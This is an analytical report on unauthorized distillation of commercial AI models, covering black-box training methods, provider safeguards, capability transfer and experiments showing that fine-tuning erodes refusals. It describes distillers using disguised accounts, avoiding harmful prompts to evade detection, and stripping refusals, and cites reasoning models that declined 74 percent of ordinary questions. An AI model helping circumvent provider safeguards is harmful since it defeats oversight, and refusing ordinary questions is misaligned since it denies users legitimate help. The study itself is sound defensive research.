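# Distillation of frontier AI models by state-linked developers: what capability transfers and which safeguards are lost

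## What is distillation, and which safeguards could it carry over?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used it for over a decade, mostly to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one. Since early 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their commercial models without permission, often through disguised accounts. They say the students end up with much of the teacher's ability but without its protections. If they are right, a state could get AI for its army or police even if foreign vendors refused to supply it.

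Whether a student turns out that way depends on how much of the teacher its developer can observe and how the training uses those observations.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Averaging the predictions of many networks gave better results than any single network, but it was too slow and computationally demanding to offer to large numbers of users. They solved this by treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network can learn by imitation. People tend to identify the knowledge with the network's parameter values instead, which makes it hard to see how it could move into a network of a different shape.

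A good image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW will give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratio between those two probabilities carries information about how the classifier generalizes, so Hinton and his co-authors trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. They called these probabilities soft targets.

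A language model produces the same kind of output for words. At each position in a text it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher is predicting the word after "She swallowed the tablet with a glass of", and only three words are possible: "water" with a score of 6, "milk" with 3 and "gravel" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 95.0, 4.7 and 0.2 percent. At a temperature of 3, they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The order is the same, but the difference between "milk" and "gravel" is now large enough to affect training.

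The student computes its own probabilities q at the same raised temperature, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities p:

L(soft) = − Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits this quantity into two parts for current models. The first is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's and is zero only when the two agree. In the example, a student that agrees perfectly has a loss of 0.83. A student that gives "water" the right probability but swaps those of "milk" and "gravel", making "gravel" the likelier of the two, has a loss of 0.99. Training on soft targets would correct this swap.

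When the correct labels are known, Hinton and his co-authors add a second term to the loss, the ordinary cross-entropy with those labels at a temperature of 1, and give it a considerably lower weight. They also multiply the soft term by T², because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T² as the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Then they removed every 3 from the transfer images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probability of "three" that the teacher gave to other digits. It still classified 98.6 percent of the test 3s correctly, after the researchers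 adjusted a single bias value to give the best test result. So a student can learn something about a subject that its training examples leave out. But this was a small image network with full access to the teacher's probabilities, and an outsider who copies a commercial language model gets much less information from it.

### When only the text is visible

Customers of a commercial model usually get only its text, not the probabilities behind it or the weights (the model's parameters). Distillation under those conditions is called black-box distillation. The most common method comes from machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016) used it in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* to shrink their own models.

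They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over complete sentences. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute that sum. They replaced the whole distribution with one output, the best sentence that a search through the teacher's candidates could find, and the loss shrank to this:

L(text) = − log q(y | x) = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

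Here x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer, and yₜ is the token at position t. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answer, so it falls as the student makes each successive token of that answer more probable. Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example prompts and answers, uses the same loss, and the only difference here is that a teacher wrote the answers.

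In Kim and Rush's English-to-German system, a student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000, even though the student learned from a single output for each source sentence instead of the teacher's whole distribution. That output accounted for 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability on average, and Kim and Rush themselves remarked that it seems a poor substitute for the distribution.

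In the tablet example, if the teacher simply writes "water", the faithful student and the one that ranks "gravel" above "milk" have the same loss, 0.05, because both gave "water" 95 percent. But a teacher that samples its words at random will write "milk" about once in twenty answers and "gravel" about once in four hundred. Averaged over enough samples, the text-only loss approaches the full cross-entropy, so in principle an outsider can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting enough answers. This is one reason providers count exchanges (one prompt and its response) when they suspect someone is distilling their model.

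*Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a more economical method, in which a proxy model first learns to imitate the closed teacher and then supplies its own probabilities as soft targets. *SODA* (2026) still treats the simpler method, fine-tuning on the teacher's text, as the standard baseline. It gives GPT-5 and Claude, from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, as examples of teachers that give outsiders only text.

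### Other uses of a teacher

Besides a strong model's answers, the most valuable thing a developer can collect is probably its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before answering. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, but a trace also gives the student model every intermediate step to imitate. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) already lists many projects in which a teacher model annotated problems with its reasoning. Providers now often withhold or summarize these traces, so some distillers ask the model to reconstruct them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one campaign asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind completed answers.

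The teacher model can also generate the tasks. The 2024 survey calls this expansion and traces it to Self-Instruct, which started with 175 handwritten instructions and had a language model produce more like them. A later project used the same approach to draw 52,000 examples from a stronger model. The developer therefore doesn't need a large set of questions, but according to the survey, the generated examples tend to resemble one another and repeat the teacher's biases.

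The teacher can also serve as a grader in reinforcement learning. The student writes its own attempts at a task, the teacher scores them, and training uses the scores as a reward signal to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A strong commercial model is a convenient grader because it can judge essays or plans that no simple program could check. Anthropic says it has seen Claude used this way, with grading rubrics. Because the student never imitates the teacher's text, it doesn't learn the teacher's way of declining requests unless the rubric rewards it.

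The remaining use is to correct the student's own attempts. A student trained only on finished answers has no guidance once it makes a mistake, because good answers don't contain that mistake. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, small errors build up in proportion to the square of the task's length. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher give feedback on what the student writes, ideally as probabilities for each next token. Outsiders don't have those probabilities, so *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a second network that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student's reward rises as its answers become harder to distinguish. A cruder version needs only a record of what the student did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges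 that several Chinese developers fed their own models' conversations with users into Claude and trained on the responses.

Much of the current interest is in agents, systems that use a model to carry out long tasks with tools. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, reusable material such as notes and tools, and the harness, which is the software that runs the workflow. Knowledge from a closed teacher can end up in any of the three. The survey's running example is a coding agent that applies too broad a fix, finds that it has broken something, undoes it, makes a narrower fix and reruns the tests. A student trained on a record of that session can learn to undo and retest as well as to write the code. Presumably it could also learn to ask permission, if the record included a request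 for it. But if the harness enforced that request, copying the model's text would not copy the check.

### Where the safeguards sit

Commercial providers protect a model at three levels. The first is behavior that the developer has trained into the weights. This includes refusal (declining harmful or forbidden requests) and authorization behavior (checking whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, and seeking approval before consequential acts). The same parameters produce both these behaviors and the model's useful answers.

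The provider runs filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as separate AI systems that check for misuse and can stop the main model from responding. If they flag a request, such as one about hacking, it goes to a weaker model and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5 percent of sessions.

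Developers also set rules about who may have an account and employ staff to enforce them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity and ban those that don't. For its strongest models, it keeps all traffic for 30 days so that investigators can look for misuse spread over many requests. OpenAI says it protects its own models in much the same way, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection and disruption of threats after the fact.

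Anthropic's product line shows that these levels can be separated. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations in those fields must apply for Mythos. The provider's system around the weights is therefore largely what keeps the public from using Mythos's full abilities in those fields, and a distiller has no copy of that system.

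Of these protections, only the trained behavior could pass to a student, because only it helps produce the text that the student imitates. A distiller may well run into a filter and get no answer, or one from a weaker model, but training a student on the remaining answers does not give it a filter. Account bans and investigators affect the text even less.

Trained behavior doesn't transfer automatically either. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) describes distilling a medical model by collecting prompts and answers, then training the student to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the answers. This loss has no term for safety. The training set held 25,000 answers to ordinary medical questions, so the loss didn't measure how the student would respond to dangerous ones. If the set had contained refusals, the same loss would have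 pushed the student toward refusing. The student's behavior also depends on its starting point, which is usually an existing model with its own learned behavior. Only experiments can show how much refusal survives in practice.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, the wording had become "do not transfer". The stronger claim is necessarily true of filters and account rules, because they are not part of the model. Whether it holds for trained refusals needs to be tested, and the answer depends on what the distiller chose to collect.

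### Permission and open weights

The mathematics of distillation is the same whether or not it is permitted. Anthropic acknowledges that leading AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Research on the method is public and international. Song and Zheng work at the Chinese company Tencent, and most of Luo's co-authors are at Chinese universities and institutes. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorization. Anthropic is an interested party, but its definition is right to focus on permission and concealment. "Unauthorized distillation" is a plainer term for training that violates the provider's terms of service.

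A company that distills its own model can also put the smaller version behind the same filters and account checks, while an outsider has to build replacements or operate without them.

Open weights make the second choice easier. A developer who publishes a model's parameters lets anyone run and alter it on their own machines. Developers often train a student from such a model (Jahan and Sun began with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta), and many students are then published the same way. After that, the publisher has no user accounts to close, and users can remove any filter. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train away refusals that survived distillation. Anthropic argues that publication multiplies the risk, because the capabilities then spread beyond any one government's control. The same is true of any capable open-weight model, distilled or not.

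### Degrees of state link

"State-linked developer" can describe very different arrangements. The link is closest when an army, police or state research institute trains the student model and decides what it will refuse and whose orders it will follow. A company may instead build a model under contract for a military or police customer, who can write such requirements into the contract. The link is weaker for private firms that have documented ties to the state, such as state ownership of shares, but whose models are general products. It is weakest when an official body happens to use a private firm's model, which the firm may never learn about if the weights are open.

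Much of the evidence linking Chinese models to the state concerns who uses them. Anthropic's September report describes a user, "likely affiliated" with the Chinese military in its assessment, who analyzed surveillance-camera data about one person with what the user believed was Kimi, a model from the private company Moonshot. It also describes engineers who used DeepSeek's service while building a case-management system for a city police bureau. If these descriptions are accurate, they show that people working for the state use these products, but not that the state directed the training or that either company built its model with such users in mind. Anthropic's February post does not make this distinction when it warns that foreign labs "can then feed" distilled capabilities into military and surveillance systems. The warning is fair as a statement of what could happen, but a claim that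 a particular lab has done so needs evidence about that lab and its customers.

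## How much capability does a student gain from a teacher's outputs?

Early experiments suggested that a student model picks up its teacher's style far more easily than its capabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the belief, then held by many in the technology industry, that anyone could nearly match ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on its answers.

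"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) describes training GPT-2 and LLaMA student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations users had shared online. Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal or better. Yet on standard tests of knowledge and programming, the students did no better than the original models, and training on more of ChatGPT's output didn't help.

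The improvement was in style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81 percent, almost as often as ChatGPT did when given the same prompts again. One student model explained a machine-learning algorithm with ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the explanation was completely wrong. Raters who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

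The same study found that imitation worked better when it targeted a single task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31, while training on the broad mix of conversations instead lowered it to 15. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the few words the test expects.

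Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a student can feasibly copy one ability, but that broadly matching the teacher would require either an enormous dataset or a better base model (the pretrained model the student starts from). They think a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows.

### What reasoning traces changed

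Student models in 2023 learned from finished answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports the results of training smaller models on R1's output. Whether R1 itself learned from an American model is disputed, but the dispute doesn't affect the paper's findings about those smaller models.

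DeepSeek had R1 generate about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used only supervised fine-tuning, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would raise the scores substantially. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

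| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
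| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, yet it came within ten points of R1 on all four tests. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, had more mixed results. It beat GPT-4o and Claude in mathematics and had a higher rating on problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site (954, against 759 and 717). But it trailed both on LiveCodeBench, and its science score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. DeepSeek called it remarkable that a model this small could beat the best closed models, though OpenAI's o1, a closed model that also reasons at length, solved 79.2 percent of the AIME problems.

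The row for reinforcement learning shows that a student trained without a teacher learned less. DeepSeek trained the Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, rewarding it for correct answers. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled model of the same size. The distilled model was also ahead by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and by less than three on MATH-500, where both models were near the maximum score.

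The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model finds. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models (7 and 16 billion parameters) failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A teacher's trace includes steps that the student would rarely produce alone. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a study of which traces teach best, similarly argues that fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can add new ways of reasoning, which later reinforcement learning can build on. This conflicts with the 2023 view that fine-tuning only brings out abilities the model already has.

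DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the large cost of training R1, the teacher model. A company pays for its teacher's training when it distills its own model, but not when it distills someone else's.

The performance of R1's students contradicts the 2023 results less than it seems to. DeepSeek tested the students on mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects on which it had trained R1, and targeted training had already worked in 2023. The base models had also improved a great deal since then. To measure what the traces contribute, a study has to change only the traces.

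### Full, shortened and missing reasoning

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) compared three kinds of training data for student models in 48 training runs. They gave questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense to two large open-weight teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and kept about 283,000 correct reasoning traces from each. Then they trained four students on the full traces, shortened traces or the answers alone. Two other models, instructed to keep the essential steps, shortened the traces to between 9 and 21 percent of their original length.

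The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, for three of the students with the Qwen teacher. These runs used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened to 14% | Shortened to 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
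| Qwen3.5, 9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the best overall result for every student and both teachers. The bare answers were the correct ones, so the last column shows roughly what a developer could achieve with no access to a teacher's reasoning. Students trained on full traces scored 7 to 14 points higher than that. When the researchers updated all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA, training on bare answers failed. The 9-billion-parameter student's score fell to 55 percent, and it kept writing until it hit the length limit on nearly every question. That looks like a failure of the training set-up, so the LoRA runs are the fairer comparison.

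Training on shortened traces kept up to 96 percent of the accuracy of training on full ones and was two to eight times faster. Griot and colleagues also cut off full traces at the same length to test whether the content of the shortened traces mattered or only their length. The smaller students mostly did clearly worse when trained on these fragments than on the rewritten traces. The accuracy lost by shortening varied by subject. The larger students lost the most in medicine, 5 to 9 points, probably because medical traces contain many specific facts, such as drug names and doses. In mathematics, the Llama student did better with shortened traces, because after training on full ones it often ran out of space before it reached an answer.

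Providers now often give summaries instead of full traces, and Anthropic says that summarizing makes copied transcripts less useful for training. Griot's figures suggest that a good student loses only 3 to 5 points when the summaries are faithful. But the summaries in the experiment were written by models with access to the whole trace and were meant to preserve its value for a reader. A provider has no reason to preserve that value, and a student could lose much more if a summary leaves out important steps.

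### How many examples it takes

More examples usually help a student that has room to learn. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a specialist model wrote explanations for chemistry problems, and researchers kept only the complete explanations that led to correct answers. As they increased the student's training set from 50,000 to 360,000 examples in steps of 50,000, its score on the chemistry task rose from 19.3 to 32.5, an average of about 4.6 points per doubling of the data. The researchers saw no sign that the student had reached its limit.

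A very small student reaches its limit much sooner. In *AgentArk* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters taught one with 0.6 billion. A moderate amount of data could help the student, but with more data it often stopped improving or got worse, particularly on school mathematics and medical questions. Carefully selected examples gave steadier results, and the paper concludes that the quality of the reasoning limits a small student more than the amount of data does.

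The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as the number. The best examples in *NaturalThoughts* were difficult problems that needed long reasoning and a variety of strategies. A developer can also reuse examples. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) taught mathematics to a weaker model, with training fixed at 16,000 example presentations. When they used fewer unique examples and repeated each one more often, the student kept its gains on olympiad-level problems.

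The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to what a student has learned, because the gain from the same number can be large or very small, depending on the tasks and the student. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns it detected had collected. The company's report doesn't give the number of exchanges, the models or the scores for that research, so outsiders cannot compare the finding with the published experiments.

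### The base model and the distance to the teacher

The choice of base model can affect a student's performance more than the teacher's outputs do. In the table from Griot's study, the Llama and Qwen students are almost the same size and trained on the same full traces, but their scores differ by 20 points. The Qwen student trained on bare answers, without reasoning, scored 78.1 percent, which is higher than any Llama result. The best Llama score was 75.4 percent, with full traces from the other teacher and all parameters trained. The effect was milder among DeepSeek's students, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on AIME. Gudibande and colleagues also found in 2023 that moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data.

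One might expect that the stronger the teacher, the better the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, showed that this is not always so. At Apple, they trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's cross-entropy on ordinary text. A lower cross-entropy means better predictions. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

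Lₛ = Lₜ + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

g = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here Lₛ is the student's cross-entropy and Lₜ is the teacher's. N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the cross-entropy the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are positive constants the researchers estimated from their experiments.

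The part in parentheses on the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so the student approaches the teacher's level with diminishing returns. The factor g describes how hard the teacher is to imitate. When the teacher improves, Lₜ falls, which directly lowers the student's cross-entropy, but g rises because a better teacher is harder to copy. Past a certain point, the second effect outweighs the first, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. According to Busbridge and colleagues, the gap depends on how well the two models can learn, measured by the ratio of Lₜ to L₀, and their relative size is only one part of that.

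The formula matched the measurements to within about 1 percent. It implies that, with enough data and computing power, a student trained without a teacher always catches up with a distilled one. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's training budget is below a threshold and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. The threshold is higher for larger students. Someone who copies a commercial model meets the second condition because another company has already paid for the teacher.

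These findings apply only partly to black-box distillation. Busbridge's students trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, while an outsider usually fine-tunes an existing model on text. The formula also predicts how well a model predicts text, not how well it writes software or solves physics problems. Still, the formula is consistent with *AgentArk*, whose tiny student gained nothing when its teacher grew beyond five cooperating agents.

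A teacher can also be too weak. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned several students on traces about how to handle harmful requests and measured their general ability with school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. When the teacher was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48 to 57 percent of its general score. The traces weren't meant to teach mathematics, so the student presumably picked up the weaker model's reasoning habits along with the subject matter.

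### Gains outside the copied tasks

In the chemistry experiment, the student improved only on the kind of problem its training data covered. Learning from a specialist's explanations raised its score on that task by 13 points, but its scores on related tasks hardly changed, and those on more distant tasks fell slightly.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found a much sharper trade-off when they compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models averaged 70.8 percent on MATH-500, up from 49.8 percent, and 20.0 percent on AIME, up from 6.7 percent, which means six correct answers out of 30 instead of two. But the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces almost stopped answering general questions. On questions about events in 2023, which lay within their training period, they got almost nothing right and declined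 to answer 74 percent of the time. The test required an exact match, which penalizes wordy models, but a refusal is more than a formatting problem. A student can therefore score much higher in mathematics and still be less useful for everyday work.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about them. It published no data to support this, but Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues, a group that includes Anthropic researchers, presented related experiments at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

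The idea is plausible, because planning a long task and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in almost any subject. If the base model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, better reasoning could help it use that knowledge. But the chemistry student and the models in Kini's study show that skills don't reliably transfer to other subjects. Transfer probably depends heavily on how varied the training data are. A campaign that collects millions of exchanges across many kinds of work is closer to the broad imitation that failed in 2023 with small datasets and weak base models. No published experiment has repeated that test at today's scale.

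### What the student's developer still has to supply

Fine-tuning on traces takes relatively little computing power because somebody has already pretrained the student. The full traces in Griot's study came to about 600 million tokens for each student. By a common rule of thumb, which Busbridge and colleagues also use, a model should see about 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter, or 180 billion tokens for a model with 9 billion parameters. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, so pretraining such a model takes about 300 times as much as fine-tuning it on the traces. Developers of small models now often pretrain on trillions of tokens, which makes the difference larger.

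A developer without its own base model can download one with open weights, such as Qwen or Llama, which DeepSeek used in its experiment. The student will then have the strengths and weaknesses of whatever model is publicly available. A larger student also needs more computing power for training and for every answer, and students trained on long traces write long answers.

Distillation also takes engineering skill. Griot's team had to check every answer and ask the teacher again when an answer was wrong. Even so, one of their smallest students failed to end its answer on 23 percent of the questions. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

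Test scores may also exaggerate how much a student has taken from its teacher. The base models may have trained on text that included the AIME 2024 problems or discussions of them. DeepSeek checked for this by giving R1, the teacher, the 2025 competition, which took place after its training. R1 solved 75 percent of those problems, compared with 79.8 percent of the 2024 problems, so memorization cannot explain most of its score. DeepSeek's check did not cover the six students. In Griot's study, many of the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, which favors a student that has learned the format.

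Recent base models may have been trained on reasoning traces before any distillation, because such text has spread across the web. To address this possibility, DeepSeek's researchers repeated their reinforcement learning experiment on a mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. So a base model with the right pretraining can develop some of this ability without a teacher. When the developer of a commercial product doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders cannot separate what the model gained this way from what it gained through distillation, which is one reason it is hard to say how much of their progress Chinese companies owe to American models.

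## Do a teacher's refusals pass to the student?

Anthropic's claim that its safeguards "do not transfer" is hardest to judge for refusals, because a student could in principle learn to refuse the same way it learns to solve equations. Three things can prevent this. The teacher's answers may include no refusals, so the student has none to imitate. Training on harmless material can erode refusals that the student already had. And a developer may delete the teacher's refusals before training, either because it wants a model that answers everything or because a refusal doesn't show how to solve a problem.

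### What the training loss leaves out

The loss in black-box distillation covers only the answers that the distiller collected. If none of them responds to anything like a harmful request h, the student's response to h depends on the model it started from and on the side effects of training. If r is a refusal, and training changes the student's parameters only slightly, then:

log q_student(r | h) ≈ log q_base(r | h) + Δθ · ∇log q_base(r | h)

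The first term on the right describes how likely the base model was to refuse. The second term is the drift, where Δθ is the change that training made to the parameters and the gradient, ∇log q_base(r | h), gives the effect of each parameter on the refusal's log-probability. A drift of −0.69 halves the chance of a refusal, from 80 percent to 40 percent, for example.

Drift will probably be negative if every training example rewards a direct answer and the parameters that produce those answers also affect how the model responds to dangerous requests. It can also be zero or positive. Researchers often start from an instruction-tuned model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, so further training can weaken its refusals more than those of a model that has only been pretrained.

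Refusals in the training data work against this drift. Deleting them leaves the student with its base model's behavior plus drift.

A developer can exclude refusals from the training data without meaning to. Griot's team, for example, kept only correct reasoning traces, which filters out refusals because they don't solve the mathematics problem. A covert distiller also has reason to avoid sending harmful prompts, since they could draw attention to its accounts.

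### The medical experiment

Jahan and Sun tested what happens when the data contain only answers to harmless questions. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to a teacher model, the medical model Meditron-7B, then chose 25,000 of the answers at random and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them with LoRA. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, and they estimated the cost at about $12.

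They then gave the teacher, the student and the untuned base model 50 handwritten harmful requests on subjects such as self-harm, drug misuse and biological weapons. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. For a larger test, they had a language model reword such requests into 5,000 new ones. The table gives the results in percent.

| Measure | Teacher | Base model | Student |
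|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 50 handwritten prompts | 66 | 46 | 86 |
| Did not refuse, same 50 prompts | 14 | 78 | 94 |
| Unsafe answers, 5,000 generated prompts | 48.9 | 47.7 | 65.3 |

Jahan and Sun conclude that "skills transfer, but safety does not." Their results don't quite support either half of that sentence.

An experiment can show that safety fails to transfer only if the teacher is safe. Meditron gave unsafe answers more often than the untuned Llama on both sets of prompts, and a student that copied it perfectly would have been unsafe on 66 percent of the handwritten ones. Meditron's two scores on the handwritten prompts are also hard to reconcile. If it refused 86 percent of them and was unsafe on 66 percent, at least half of its answers counted as both refusals and unsafe. Some of the published answers combine a warning with a partial reply, which may explain the overlap.

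The stronger finding is that the student became much less safe than the base model it started from, so the drift in the formula was large and negative. Fifty prompts are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, but they leave little doubt about its direction. The student gave 43 unsafe answers and the base model gave 23. Their labels differed on 22 prompts, which implies that the student was the unsafe one on 21 of them.

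Lost refusals explain only part of this. The base model had refused 22 percent of the prompts, so at most 22 of the 40 points can come from requests that it used to refuse. The rest come from prompts that both models answered, where the classifier flagged only the student's answer as dangerous. Training on thousands of direct medical answers may have taught the student to be more specific. In the larger test, the classifier flagged 1,685 of the student's answers for specialized advice, such as doses or procedures, compared with 930 of the base model's.

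Even a little training was harmful. A student trained on only 1,000 answers, all to questions about medical research papers, was unsafe on 68 percent of the handwritten prompts. The figure was 76 percent with 5,000 answers from the mixed set and 86 percent with 10,000.

As for skills, Jahan and Sun measured how closely the student's answers resembled the teacher's, not whether they were medically correct. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the student scored 0.42 against the teacher, lower than the untuned base model's 0.50. Their discussion gives the student's similarity to the teacher as 0.54, but in their table that is its similarity to the base model. They showed that a developer can damage a model's safety very cheaply, but not that it can copy a medical model for $12.

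### Erosion with better teachers

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used teachers and students that both had ordinary refusal training. In each of three model families, a larger instruction-tuned model taught a smaller one, using about 15,000 everyday instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider wouldn't have.

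The researchers varied the format of the training text. Chat models normally receive conversations with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers trained some students on text with these markers (chat format) and others on plain text, but ran the safety tests on all of them in chat format. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from two collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, that each student complied with. The last column is for students trained in chat format on the reference answers alone, without a teacher.

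| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
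| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

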